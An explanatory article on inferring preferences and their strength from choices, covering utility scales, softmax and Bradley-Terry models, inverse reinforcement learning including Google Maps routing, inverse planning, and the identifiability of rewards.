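# Inferring what people and animals prefer, and how strongly, from their choices and by imagining their position

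## What is a preference, and what does its weight measure?

Preference inference is the attempt to work out what a person or an animal wants, and how much, from evidence such as choices, words and behaviour. Economists do it to predict demand, and welfare scientists do it to decide what an animal's enclosure should contain. AI developers do it because a system meant to serve someone needs some estimate of what would serve them. A preference is a subject's ranking of one outcome above another, whether shown in choices, words or feelings. These can rank the same outcomes differently.

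Suppose Ana tells her doctor that she wants to eat less sugar. She walks past a bakery on twenty working mornings and buys a pastry on fifteen of them. Most days she feels a pull towards the window before she has thought about breakfast. She enjoys perhaps six of the pastries and barely tastes the others, which she eats at her desk while reading email.

Ana's judgement that less sugar would be better for her is a belief-like preference. Her purchases show a choice-based preference, which is what she picks or would pick. The pull towards the window is a felt desire. It draws her attention to the pastries, and she can feel it even on the five mornings when she walks on. The pleasure of the six good pastries is a hedonic state. What she told the doctor is only evidence about her judgement, since patients may say such things to doctors without believing them. Tomasik (2006) observes in *Hedonistic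 vs. Preference Utilitarianism* that someone's spoken preference may reflect confusion, misinformation or social convention.

A helper could try to infer any of the four, and which one it chooses changes what it does. If an assistant orders Ana's breakfast to match her choices, it will order pastries. If it follows her judgement, it will order fruit. If it aims for her pleasure, it will save the pastry for a morning when she has time to taste it, and if it aims to satisfy her cravings, it will have the pastry ready when her craving is strongest.

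An estimator cannot safely use enjoyment, desire or considered judgement to measure one another. Liking and wanting appear to depend on different brain systems, so a drug user may crave a dose that brings little enjoyment and wish the craving would go away. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a drug that causes an intense desire for another dose every morning, which is always satisfied at once, with no pleasure or pain at any stage. Counting satisfied desires would make this an excellent life, but many people judging their lives as a whole would presumably decline it. Counting only considered judgements would leave out any animal that suffers without forming judgements about its life.

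Research on AI alignment, the project of getting AI systems to act in line with human values, often passes over this choice. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a review of 94 papers, found that most do not define values and use "preferences" as a stand-in. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, call the dominant approach preferentist. It models people as roughly maximising the satisfaction of their preferences, then sets AI systems the goal of maximising that satisfaction. A brief from IEAI (2026), an AI ethics institute in Munich, extends the word even to explainability, which it suggests reading as a preference for models that set out how they reach decisions.

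In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice, without reference to mental states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) sets out two objections. The first is that choices depend on beliefs. If Ana thinks the bran muffin contains no sugar, her buying it is no evidence against her resolution. The second is that people have preferences about things they cannot choose between, such as winning first or second prize in a lottery. Defenders reply that economists often don't need to know what causes a choice. That seems right for forecasting a bakery's sales, but it is less convincing for an assistant that will have to act for Ana in situations where she has never chosen anything.

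### Utility and reward

A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for more preferred outcomes. Suppose Ana ranks a pastry above fruit and fruit above no breakfast. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent that ranking, and so do 900, 2 and 1. Such a scale is ordinal, meaning that only the order of the numbers matters. For a finite set of options, Ana's ranking has an ordinal scale if it is complete (she can compare every pair) and transitive (if pastry ranks at least as high as fruit, and fruit at least as high as no breakfast, then pastry ranks at least as high as no breakfast).

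Ordinal numbers record only the order of options, so their averages are not a reliable way to compare gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives an example. A coin flip between options numbered 2 and 4 averages 3, and a coin flip between options numbered 0 and 5 averages 2.5. Raising the 5 to 10 keeps the four options in the same order but raises the second average to 5, which puts the second gamble ahead. A system that has only someone's ranking of outcomes therefore cannot, in general, choose between gambles on her behalf.

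A cardinal scale also fixes the relative size of the gaps between options. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, proposed to build one from preferences among lotteries. A traveller might rank Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam. We offer her either Bangkok for certain or a lottery between the other two, and adjust the chance of Cardiff until she is indifferent. If that happens at 3/4, and we set Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok must be at 3/4, because 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4. If we instead set Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok must be at 4. The two scales have different zero points and units, like Celsius and Fahrenheit, but on both the step from Amsterdam to Bangkok is three times the step from Bangkok to Cardiff.

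This calculation assumes that she values a lottery at its expected utility, the average of its prizes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a utility function can represent her preferences this way if and only if her ranking of lotteries meets four conditions. The ranking must be complete and transitive. It must be continuous, which means that for any three ranked outcomes, some mixture of the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. It must also satisfy independence, which means that mixing two options with the same third option, at the same odds, never reverses their order. If these conditions hold, her choices among lotteries determine the utility function except for its zero point and its unit. Quiggin (2002), in *Expected utility*, recounts that this work revived utility just after economists had rebuilt their subject on preferences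 alone and seemed to have got rid of it for good.

People are known to violate independence. Maurice Allais published the classic problem in 1953. In a version with 100 tickets, many people choose 2,400 dollars for certain over a gamble in which 33 tickets pay 2,500, 66 pay 2,400 and one pays nothing. When the same people are offered either 33 tickets that pay 2,500 or 34 that pay 2,400, with all other tickets worthless, they choose the 33 tickets. If the utility of nothing is zero, the first choice implies that 0.34 × u(2,400) is greater than 0.33 × u(2,500), and the second implies that it is smaller. No utility function fits both choices, so for people who choose this way, the measured utility gaps can depend on which lotteries the experimenter offered.

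When a traveller meets every condition, the resulting number describes how she trades risks, which need not match how much satisfaction she would get from each trip. She may have held out for a 3/4 chance of Cardiff because she would enjoy Bangkok almost as much. Or she may find the three trips evenly spaced in enjoyment but hate the risk of ending up in Amsterdam. The number is 3/4 in both cases. Tomasik makes this point about happiness as Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, conceived it, but mentions that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng disagrees. Ng argues that the number does match satisfaction once one allows for people's limited ability to notice small differences.

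AI researchers more often work with a reward function, which assigns numbers to states or actions in a model of sequential behaviour. The modelled agent tries to maximise the total. In *The Nature of Preferences*, a chapter of a book on training language models from human feedback, Lambert traces the term to experiments on animal learning. If Ana's reward is +3 for eating a pastry and −1 for each of five sluggish days afterwards, the total is −2 and the modelled Ana doesn't buy the pastry. But reinforcement learning commonly multiplies later rewards by a discount factor for each step of delay. With a factor of 0.5 per day, the five bad days add up to only about −0.97, so the total is +2.03 and she buys it. A reward function therefore ranks courses of action only once someone has also decided how to count future rewards, whereas a utility function over whole outcomes already includes such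 trade-offs.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that a Markovian reward, one that depends only on the present state and action, cannot express preferences that extend over time. For example, Ana might be content with two pastries a week and unhappy with five. A designer can add a running pastry count to the state, but has to know beforehand that the count matters to her. Lambert adds that reinforcement learning uses a fixed number for a given state and action, while human preferences keep changing.

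### Weight within a person, between people, and in the estimate

Within one subject, the strength, or weight, of a preference is relative to her other preferences. For example, the traveller prefers Bangkok to Amsterdam three times as strongly as she prefers Cardiff to Bangkok. Tomasik compares this kind of strength to an election inside the brain, as a way of thinking about it rather than measuring it. Staying up to answer an online comment may win by 55% to 45%, while pulling a hand out of scalding water wins by a landslide, with far more neurons voting.

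Lottery choices cannot show how strong one subject's preference is relative to another's. In another of his examples, Chris cares only about building domino towers and Dorothy only about preventing them. If Dorothy's preference counts 2 and Chris's counts 1, the towers should not go up, but the 2 is stipulated. Two travellers may share the same ranking and the same indifference point at 3/4, although for one the trips range from living hell to a dream come true and for the other from bad to quite bad. Multiplying all of one traveller's utilities by ten would change none of her choices. Adding up preferences across people therefore requires a further assumption, such as a normalisation rule that puts everyone on a common scale.

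An estimator's confidence that someone has a preference is separate from the preference's weight. Suppose an assistant is 95% sure that Ana prefers tea to coffee by 1 unit, and 60% sure that she prefers an undisturbed night to a midnight alert by 20 units. In each case, if the assistant is wrong, she is indifferent. The expected gain is 0.95 units from giving her tea and 12 units from letting her sleep. An assistant that used its confidence as the weight would put the tea ahead of her sleep. More data could raise the 60% to 99% without changing how much she wants an undisturbed night.

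### Two routes to an estimate

An observed-choice method infers the preferences that would best explain what the subject did. Economists call the results revealed preferences. In AI, inverse reinforcement learning uses the same idea to infer a reward function from recorded behaviour in a sequential task, and reinforcement learning from human feedback uses it to fit a reward function to people's comparisons of a system's outputs. The idea also underlies recommender systems built on the assumption that people find most rewarding whatever they are most likely to engage with. Since nobody chooses with perfect consistency, these methods often rely on a softmax choice model, in which better options are chosen more often but not always. For Ana, such a method would use her fifteen purchases, her five refusals and whatever else was on the shelf to find the utilities that make this record most probable.

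In an imagined-perspective method, the estimator imagines being in the subject's position, with her tastes, history and circumstances as far as he knows them, and asks what he would want. A friend deciding what breakfast to pick up for Ana does this. A developer does it in a looser sense by giving a language model one person's data and having it answer as that person. The method can also be used for subjects who cannot describe what they want. Tomasik considers a mouse in pain, which presumably never thinks "I wish this pain would stop". On his account, concern for the mouse comes from recognizing through empathy that the wish exists and matters to it.

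### What an estimate is checked against

The easiest test of an estimator is whether it predicts later choices, such as the ones Ana made on mornings hidden from it. The rule "she always buys a pastry" is right on 75% of the twenty mornings but involves no understanding of her. A better model would beat that figure, but even a perfect model of her habits would pass the test if she didn't want to have them.

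Considered judgement sets a more demanding standard. The philosopher Richard Arneson defined a person's ideally considered preferences as those she would have after deliberating thoroughly while calm, fully informed and free of reasoning errors. Ana's would probably favour less sugar, but it is hard to be certain because, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on preferences, there seems to be no easy way to determine anyone's ideal preferences. Different ways of idealising may also give different answers. Tomasik finds this troubling but still thinks it better to pick a plausible procedure than to give up on idealising.

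The remaining candidate is experienced welfare, or how breakfast actually went. Tomasik would arguably give this the most weight, counting the brain's response to an event for more than the person's forecast or memory of it. By that test, nine of the fifteen pastries were nearly wasted. But he is wary of acting on such findings over someone's objections, since an outsider's judgment could easily be less accurate than the person's own introspection.

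Better measurement would not make these checks agree, because people choose for reasons other than their own welfare. A monk fasts for two weeks in pursuit of a higher calling, and many people say they would refuse to enter a machine that guaranteed bliss. If preferences include commitments like these, they cannot closely match both what people choose and what is good for them. The checks also apply to different times in a person's life. Ana wants the pastry this morning, but she may have to live with the results when she is older. A claim that a method recovers preferences accurately therefore means little unless its author says which check was used.

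All of this assumes that Ana has a preference for the estimate to match. Some psychologists and philosophers deny that people have such preferences, at least for part of what they choose. John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson hold that people construct their overall preferences when someone elicits them, so the setting and wording of the question partly determine the answer. Robert Nozick held that reasons have no weights until a person assigns them in deciding: "The process not only weighs reasons, it (also) weights them." Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also treat preferences as built from reasons and values rather than as basic. Lambert reports that some behavioural economists go further, holding that preferences do not exist and that the term is only a convenient tool for capturing predispositions, norms and duties indirectly.

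When a person has not ranked two options, whether an estimate of her preference can be right depends on why she has not ranked them. Ana may never have compared two new pastries, but one bite of each would settle which she prefers, and only one result is possible. An estimate can then be right before she knows the answer herself. Her choice of career may instead be open because she could complete the ranking in several ways and nothing in her yet favours one of them. A confident estimate would then be wrong about her present state, even if she later went along with it. Some comparisons may never be resolved. For example, people may be unable to say whether they would rather lose the pyramids of Giza or the giant panda.

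The view that people construct their preferences when asked seems strongest for unfamiliar, complex options and weak for a preference like wanting to pull one's hand out of scalding water. Evidence that wording shifts people's answers does not by itself show that they have no stable preference, since a bathroom scale that reads differently on carpet is still responding to a person's weight. Ana's breakfast choices probably fall somewhere in between. She already liked butter and sugar before anyone asked, but she may not have already ranked that taste against her health.

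## How are preferences inferred from observed choices?

Samuelson's proposal to define preference by choice included a consistency test. A shopper who buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another reveals that she prefers the basket she bought. If her preferences are stable, she should never buy the other basket when she can still afford the first. Economists call this the weak axiom of revealed preference. If her choices also pass a stronger version, which rules out cycles among three or more baskets, an economist can treat her as maximising a utility function and work out part of her ranking from what she buys at different prices.

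Ana fails the test because she bought the pastry fifteen times and refused it five times at the same price. Each purchase reveals that she prefers the pastry to walking on, and each refusal reveals the opposite. In this strict form, the theory cannot use the fact that she bought three times as often as she refused.

Economists dealt with this by adding chance. In Daniel McFadden's random utility model of 1973, an option's utility has one part that the observer can model and another that he cannot see. Ana knows how hungry she is and whether she is late for a meeting. She may pick the better option every single morning, but an observer who lacks this information can only give odds. If the hidden parts are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right, the probability that she picks A over B is

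P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(uA − uB)))

This is the softmax choice model for two options. The terms uA and uB are the parts of each option's utility that the observer can model, and exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. The parameter β (beta) sets how consistent the chooser looks. At β = 0 she is equally likely to pick either option, and as β grows, her probability of picking the better one approaches 100%. With β = 1, she picks A 73% of the time if its utility is 1 unit higher than B's and 95% of the time if it is 3 units higher. With more than two options, the probability of picking each one is its exp(βu) divided by the sum of exp(βu) over all of them.

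Ana's odds of buying are 15 to 5, or 3. In the formula, the natural logarithm of the odds equals β(uA − uB), so with β = 1 the pastry's utility is higher by about 1.1 units. A β of 2 and a difference of 0.55 fit her choices equally well, which matters for measuring the strength of her preference.

The Gumbel shape is partly a convenience, because other natural distributions, such as the normal, give no simple formula. Rawat and Rust (2026) explain this in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of methods from economics and computer science. They also call it restrictive to assume that hidden influences are independent from one occasion to the next. If Ana's five refusals all came from one week when she had a stomach bug, treating them as five separate pieces of evidence would overstate how much they reveal about her preferences.

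Researchers also disagree about what the randomness is. In McFadden's model, it comes from circumstances that the observer missed, so Ana may have been right to walk on each time. In other models, it is error, so some of those refusals, or some of the purchases, were mistakes. Rawat and Rust also cite work by Filip Matejka and Alisdair McKay, who derived the softmax formula from the effort of paying attention to one's options. All three accounts can produce the same probabilities, but they have different implications for whether an assistant should correct Ana's choices or copy them.

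### Working backwards from four choices

The softmax formula gives the probability of a choice given a set of preferences. Bayes' rule uses that probability to infer preferences from choices. After a choice is observed, the odds of one hypothesis about preferences against another equal the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of the choice's probability under the first hypothesis to its probability under the second.

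Suppose we think a colleague of Ana's is equally likely to value A more than B by 1 unit or B more than A by 1 unit, with β = 1 in both cases. If she values A more, she picks A with probability 0.731 and B with probability 0.269. If she values B more, these probabilities swap. Seeing her pick A therefore multiplies the odds that she values A more by 0.731/0.269, which is e, and seeing her pick B multiplies them by 1/e.

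She picks A three times and B once. The odds that she prefers A start at 1 and become e × e × e × 1/e = e², or about 7.4, so the probability that she prefers A is 7.4/8.4, or about 0.88. The order of her choices makes no difference. To predict her next choice, we average over both hypotheses. The probability that she picks A is 0.88 × 0.731 + 0.12 × 0.269, or about 0.68, which is somewhat lower than the 75% rate at which she has picked it so far.

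The 0.88 depends on our starting probabilities, the value of β and the hypotheses we consider. If we had initially thought she was nine times as likely to prefer B as A, the same four choices would leave the probability that she prefers A at only 0.45. If we had assumed β = 2, each choice would change the odds by a factor of e², and the answer would be 0.98. Adding a third, initially equally likely hypothesis, that she is indifferent, lowers the probability that she prefers A to 0.58, because her four choices have a probability of 0.0625 if she is indifferent, compared with 0.105 if she prefers A and 0.014 if she prefers B. Real applications usually consider a continuous range of utilities instead of two or three, but the arithmetic works the same way.

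### Ratings of AI outputs

In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a model for paired comparisons, such as tasting trials in which a judge compares two samples at a time. Each item has a score, and the probability that it wins depends on the difference between its score and the other item's. With scores on a logarithmic scale, the model is the two-option softmax formula with β set to 1.

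Developers use the Bradley-Terry model when they train language models from human feedback. A rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks one. A reward model, usually a neural network, gives the answers scores rA and rB, and the developers assume that the rater picks A with probability 1/(1 + exp(−(rA − rB))). They then adjust the network to make the recorded picks more probable. If the rater picked A and its score is 0.2 higher than B's, the formula gives that pick a probability of 55%. Raising the difference to 2 raises the probability to 88%. The network also learns which features of an answer tend to go with being picked, because it has to score answers that nobody has rated.

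*Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) treats this kind of training as a form of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Only differences between scores affect the probabilities, so the zero point is as arbitrary as on the traveller's utility scale. Developers also commonly pool the choices of many raters. If six in ten raters always prefer the brief answer and four always prefer the detailed one, the fitted model scores the brief answer about 0.4 higher. The difference would be the same if all ten raters were nearly indifferent and each chose the brief answer 60% of the time.

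### From single choices to sequences

A cyclist who turns right at a junction usually cares about what comes after the turn, not the turn itself, so an observer needs a model of where each action leads to infer his preferences.

The standard model is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states s, the actions a available in each, the probability p(s′ | s, a) that an action leads to a next state s′, a reward r(s, a), and the discount factor γ (gamma) for later rewards. The best total that an agent can expect from a state is the state's value, V(s), which satisfies the Bellman equation:

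V(s) = max over a of [ r(s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

The value of a state is the immediate reward from the best action plus the discounted value of every possible next state, each weighted by its probability under that action. Because each state's value depends on the values of the states after it, a computer can start at the destination and work backwards.

For example, Ben cycles home from work. At a junction, he can turn left onto a hill road that takes 10 minutes and has one steep climb, or right onto a flat river path that takes 14 minutes. Over ten days, he takes the river path eight times. We give each minute a reward of −1 and the climb a reward of −h, and want to infer h. Route models often leave out discounting, so we set the discount factor γ to 1.

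IRL starts with a guess at the reward, say h = 1, and solves for the behaviour that reward would produce. The hill road is then worth −11 and the river path −14, so a softmax chooser with β = 1 would take the river path on only 5% of days. Ben took it on 80%, so he must dislike the climb more than we guessed. At h = 6 the predicted share is 88%, which is too high. At about h = 5.4 it is 80%, and the search stops. Under this model, Ben would ride an extra 5.4 minutes to avoid the climb. That number also includes the effect of any other difference between the routes, such as a nice view of the river.

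### How IRL algorithms choose a reward

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal and worked out all the reward functions that would make it so. There are many of these. If Ben always took the river path, any h of 4 or more would explain it, and so would a reward of zero for everything. They therefore added a rule of thumb, choosing the reward that makes the observed behaviour beat the alternatives by as much as possible. The resulting problem is a linear programme, which computers solve efficiently. Two of their three algorithms require as input what the agent would do in every state, and the third uses a finite set of recorded trajectories.

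The assumption of optimal behaviour does not fit Ben's actual record well. Both of his routes are optimal only if h is exactly 4, but then he would be indifferent between them, which would not explain why he took the river path eight times instead of two. Rawat and Rust report a more general objection from Brian Ziebart and colleagues, that it is a mistake to require the observed behaviour to score clearly better than the alternatives, because real demonstrations are noisy and researchers' lists of features inevitably leave out things that the person cared about.

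Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Ben's features are minutes and climbs, and his trips average 13.2 minutes and 0.2 climbs. A machine that matches both averages will earn the same average reward as Ben whatever his weights are, as long as he cares only about those features, so it doesn't need to learn how much he dislikes climbs. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) extended the Bayesian calculation above to whole reward functions. Their algorithm returns a probability for each candidate function instead of choosing one.

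Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also matched average feature totals, but many different mixtures of routes can have the same averages. They chose the mixture with the highest entropy, which is the one that spreads probability as evenly as the averages allow. It gives each route the probability

P(route) = exp(θ · f) / Z

where f lists the route's feature totals, θ (theta) lists the reward for one unit of each feature, θ · f is the route's total reward, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the softmax formula again, now over whole routes.

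To fit the weights, the algorithm compares the observed feature totals with the totals that its current weights predict. At h = 1 it predicts 0.95 climbs per trip for Ben, who averaged 0.2, so it raises h, the penalty for climbing. It stops when the two numbers match, at an h of about 5.4, which is also the value that makes Ben's recorded trips most probable. A city has too many routes to list, so the algorithm first works backwards from the destination to find the probability of each turn, then forwards from the start to calculate how often a simulated driver would use each road.

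Ziebart and colleagues argue that it matters whether the softmax applies to whole routes or to single turns. If three routes are equally good and two of them share the same first turn, a softmax over whole routes gives each a probability of one third. A softmax at each turn gives the separate route 50% and the others 25% each. If drivers split evenly among the three routes, fitting the turn-by-turn model would wrongly suggest that they dislike the separate route. The whole-route model can lead to the opposite mistake. If the two routes that share a turn are nearly identical, drivers may think of them as one, and 50%, 25% and 25% may be closer to their actual choices.

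The team tested the method on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, whose GPS devices recorded over 100,000 miles in 12 weeks. The road network had more than 300,000 segments, which the team described by road type, speed, number of lanes and the turns between them. After training on a fifth of the usable trips, the model predicted routes for the other 7,403 from their start and end points. On average, its most likely route matched 79% of the distance of the driver's actual route, and it matched at least 90% on 53% of trips. (Rawat and Rust's survey overstates this result as nearly 80% of paths predicted correctly.) Predicting the fastest route scored 72% and 43% on the same two measures. The learned preferences were therefore modestly better at predicting routes than a simple rule, perhaps because taxi drivers mostly want the fastest route. The team fitted one set of weights to all 25 drivers, so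 the results describe their collective preferences rather than any one driver's.

### Why economists reached the same equations

Economists had been solving a similar problem since the 1980s under the name of dynamic discrete choice. John Rust, one of the survey's two authors, extended McFadden's model in 1987 to people who plan ahead. In every period, each action has a reward that the researcher can model and a hidden Gumbel part that only the person sees. The person's choices then follow the softmax formula, with each option's utility replaced by its value Q(s, a), which is the reward now plus the discounted value of what follows. The value of a state becomes

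V(s) = σ log Σ exp(Q(s, a) / σ)

where the sum runs over the available actions and σ (sigma), which is 1/β, measures how much the hidden parts vary. As σ shrinks to zero, this turns back into the ordinary Bellman equation.

Maximum-entropy IRL arrives at the same formula without hidden rewards. It can do so by giving the agent a bonus for varied behaviour, equal to σ times the entropy of its choices. Rawat and Rust show that the results agree because the hidden part of the reward, averaged over the actions the person actually takes, equals σ times that entropy.

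Suppose two bakeries each have a modelled value of 0, and σ is 1. The formula then gives a value of log 2, or about 0.69, for having both to choose from. In the economists' version, this is what Ana gains by going to whichever bakery suits her that morning, while in the entropy version it is the entropy of a fair coin flip between the two. *Trajectory Modeling via Random Utility* (2021) takes the economists' view, assuming that drivers choose optimally using information that the observer lacks, and derives maximum-entropy IRL as a special case. Rawat and Rust find the economists' version more plausible as psychology, since it is not clear why anyone would care about the entropy of their own behaviour.

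IRL researchers mostly want a reward function that can train a machine, while economists want to know what people would do under policies that nobody has tried. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues, for example, estimated Danish car owners' preferences under the country's very high tax on new cars. When they simulated a lower car tax combined with a higher petrol tax, most citizens were better off, tax revenue rose and emissions fell. Nobody has checked this forecast against a real reform, but Rawat and Rust cite field experiments in which researchers fitted a model to the control group alone and accurately predicted how the treatment group's behaviour would change. This is much harder than predicting more of the same behaviour, so success suggests that the model had captured something stable about what people wanted.

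### Google Maps

The largest published use of IRL on real-world data appears to be in Google Maps. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes and colleagues (2023) built a Markov decision process with 200 million states, whose states are road segments and whose actions are turns. Their largest reward function had 360 million parameters, including a separate one for every connection in the road network. They trained it on 110 million routes from trips people had made with navigation switched on.

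Solving a network this large again for every proposed reward would be very slow, so the team split the world into regions and trained a separate model for each. They also used the full softmax calculation only for the first few steps of a trip and assumed the driver follows the single best route after that. Using ten steps gave the most accurate routes, and training was 70% faster than with the maximum-entropy method. The team suggests this may be closer to how people plan, since a driver might weigh many nearby turns but only roughly estimate the rest of the trip.

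They compared the result with the fastest route, adjusted by hand-tuned penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads. The reported 16% to 24% improvement in route quality is a relative increase in the number of trips on which the predicted route matched the real one from start to finish. For driving worldwide, the share of these exact matches rose from 42.8% to 49.6%. For mopeds and scooters, which the team could test only in nine metropolitan areas, it rose from 44.8% to 55.6%. About half of the predicted driving routes still don't match exactly, although many of them overlap heavily with the route the driver took.

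Most of the gain came from the detailed reward function. In the nine areas, a simple weighted sum of road features raised exact matches for driving from 42.7% to 45.5%, while the full reward function reached 50.3%. The new algorithm accounts for little of the gain, since it beat the next-best IRL method by less than half a percent.

Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that their model will inadvertently learn some rewards that do not reflect what users want. In Nottingham, for example, Google's map had marked a road as private property because it had a gate, although the gate is never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, and the model added a large positive reward to that segment. The model could correct the map's error only through the rewards, so the correction looks like a preference for that road. This improves the recommended routes but would mislead anyone who read the rewards as a description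 of people's preferences. The trips also come from people who were using navigation, so some of their choices may only reflect what the app had suggested.

### How people read each other

Some cognitive scientists think people make the same kind of inference about one another. Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum called it inverse planning in 2009. In their experiments, people watched a simple figure move around a maze with several marked goals and judged which goal it was heading for. The researchers modelled the figure as taking roughly efficient paths, with some softmax noise, and used Bayes' rule to infer its goal from its path. The model's inferences closely matched people's judgements, including how those judgements changed when the figure turned a corner or doubled back. A later version of the model also infers what the agent believes, so it can explain why someone would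 walk to a closed café that they think is open.

Julian Jara-Ettinger and colleagues proposed in 2016 that people explain each other's behaviour with a "naive utility calculus", assuming that everyone weighs rewards against costs. If Ana's colleague has crackers on her desk but crosses the office for a biscuit, we conclude from the extra walk that she much prefers biscuits. If both were across the office, we would learn only that she prefers biscuits, not how strongly. We may also take into account that the same walk is harder for someone with a sprained ankle.

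People's judgements can closely match these models' answers even if people do not carry out Bayesian calculations. In easy mazes, a simpler habit, such as guessing that someone wants whatever lies straight ahead of them, can give similar answers. Mazes that force detours make it easier to tell the two apart. Observers can also agree with the models and with each other and still be wrong about what someone wants.

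In most studies nobody knows the true preference, but one experiment on polite speech avoided this problem by assigning people their goals. As Murthy and colleagues describe it, Yoon and colleagues (2020) asked people what they would say to someone whose work, such as a cake, had turned out badly. Some participants were told to be informative, some to be kind, and some to be both. The researchers fitted a softmax model in which a speaker weighs the truth, the listener's feelings, and how honest or kind she wants to appear. People told to be both informative and kind chose more indirect phrases for bad work, such as calling a one-star cake "not amazing". The weights the model recovered for truth and kindness were in line with the instructions. This is encouraging, but the participants were playing a role in a simple task with eight possible replies. Outside the laboratory, people have many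 more goals, and a researcher has to guess which ones to put in the model.

Murthy and colleagues then fitted the same model to the answers of several language models. When they told the systems to be informative or kind, the recovered weights shifted in the expected direction, and by more than they had for people. On answers not used for fitting, the fitted weights had an average squared error of 0.03, compared with 0.06 for random weights. Random weights are easy to beat, however, and a model built on quite different goals might predict the answers equally well.

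## Can behaviour alone settle what someone wants?

Two models can predict exactly the same choices but attribute different preferences to the person making them. A preference is identifiable from a given kind of data if an unlimited amount of that data would leave only one possible answer. If Ben's preference is not identifiable from his rides home, recording another thousand of them would make an estimate look more precise without ruling out the other explanations.

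Even if a person is perfectly rational, different preferences could explain the same choices. An observer can rule out most of these explanations by watching the person in different situations. If the observer doesn't know how rational the person is, more explanations become possible, and the observer can't rule these out, however many situations they watch.

### Rewards that produce the same behaviour

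The zero point and unit of rewards are arbitrary for an agent who always acts optimally, just as they are on the traveller's utility scale. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat this as just a choice of representation, like counting in dollars or cents.

A constant reward is harder to deal with, because it makes every route home optimal for Ben, so no observations of an optimal agent can rule it out. Amin and Singh therefore only require an algorithm to find the right reward when the agent is not indifferent. The softmax model avoids the problem, because an indifferent Ben would take each road about half the time.

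Potential shaping is harder to spot. Suppose we add 3 points to Ben's reward whenever he enters the riverside park and subtract 3 whenever he leaves it. Every ride home that enters the park also leaves it, so each route's total reward stays the same and Ben rides as before. In general, we can give each state s any number Φ(s), called its potential, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. Andrew Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that this never changes which behaviour is optimal. We therefore cannot tell from Ben's routes whether he enjoys arriving in the park and dislikes leaving it, or has no feelings about either.

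Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out every reward that fits a softmax chooser whose consistency the observer already knows. Choose any value V(s) for each state. Exactly one reward function then produces both those values and the observed behaviour:

r(s, a) = σ log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the person takes action a in state s, and σ is 1/β as before. Counting the unknowns gives the same answer. A town with 100 junctions and three turns at each has 300 rewards to find. The probabilities at each junction must add up to 1, so even perfect data provide only 200 independent numbers, two at each junction. That leaves 100 free, one for each junction.

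Cao and colleagues describe the basic difficulty as separating immediate rewards from future ones. Suppose Ben's employer offers him extra shifts and pays for them a month later. Let x be the reward of working a shift and y the reward of the pay. Refusing is worth 0, β = 1, and the discount factor is 0.9 per month. If Ben accepts 83% of the shifts, then x + 0.9y = 1.6. He may dislike the work and want the money (x = −2, y = 4), or enjoy the work and not care about the money (x = 1.6, y = 0). Both explanations fit his choices equally well, however many shifts he is offered on these terms.

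### What different situations reveal

If the employer stopped paying for extra shifts, Ben would accept 12% of them if he works for the money, but still accept 83% if he enjoys the work. A change in his patience would also help tell these motives apart. With a discount factor of 0.5, he would accept half the shifts if he works for the money, and again 83% if he enjoys the work.

Cao and colleagues prove the general result that observing behaviour driven by the same reward under two different discount factors, or in sufficiently different environments, determines the reward up to a constant. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives the exact condition for this when two people share a reward function but act in different environments. Each environment adds one unknown value per state, and the equations linking the two environments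 must leave only a single combination of these values free. Two environments that are too alike do not meet this condition.

An experimenter who can build any environment needs only a few. Amin and Singh show that the number needed grows with the logarithm of the number of states, so doubling the states adds a roughly fixed number of experiments. If she must pick from a limited set of environments, choosing the one that would reveal the most each time is close to the best strategy.

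Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this idea into a procedure for cases where demonstrations are hard to obtain. Their algorithm first cycles through all the available environments to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then requests each new demonstration in the environment where the expert's behaviour depends most on the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. In their experiments, it needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods to learn a reward that worked equally well across environments. This suits a robotics laboratory, where it is easy to change an object's friction but skilled operators have limited time. With people's ordinary preferences, the informative experiment may be impractical, since finding out whether Ben works for the money would require someone to stop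 paying him.

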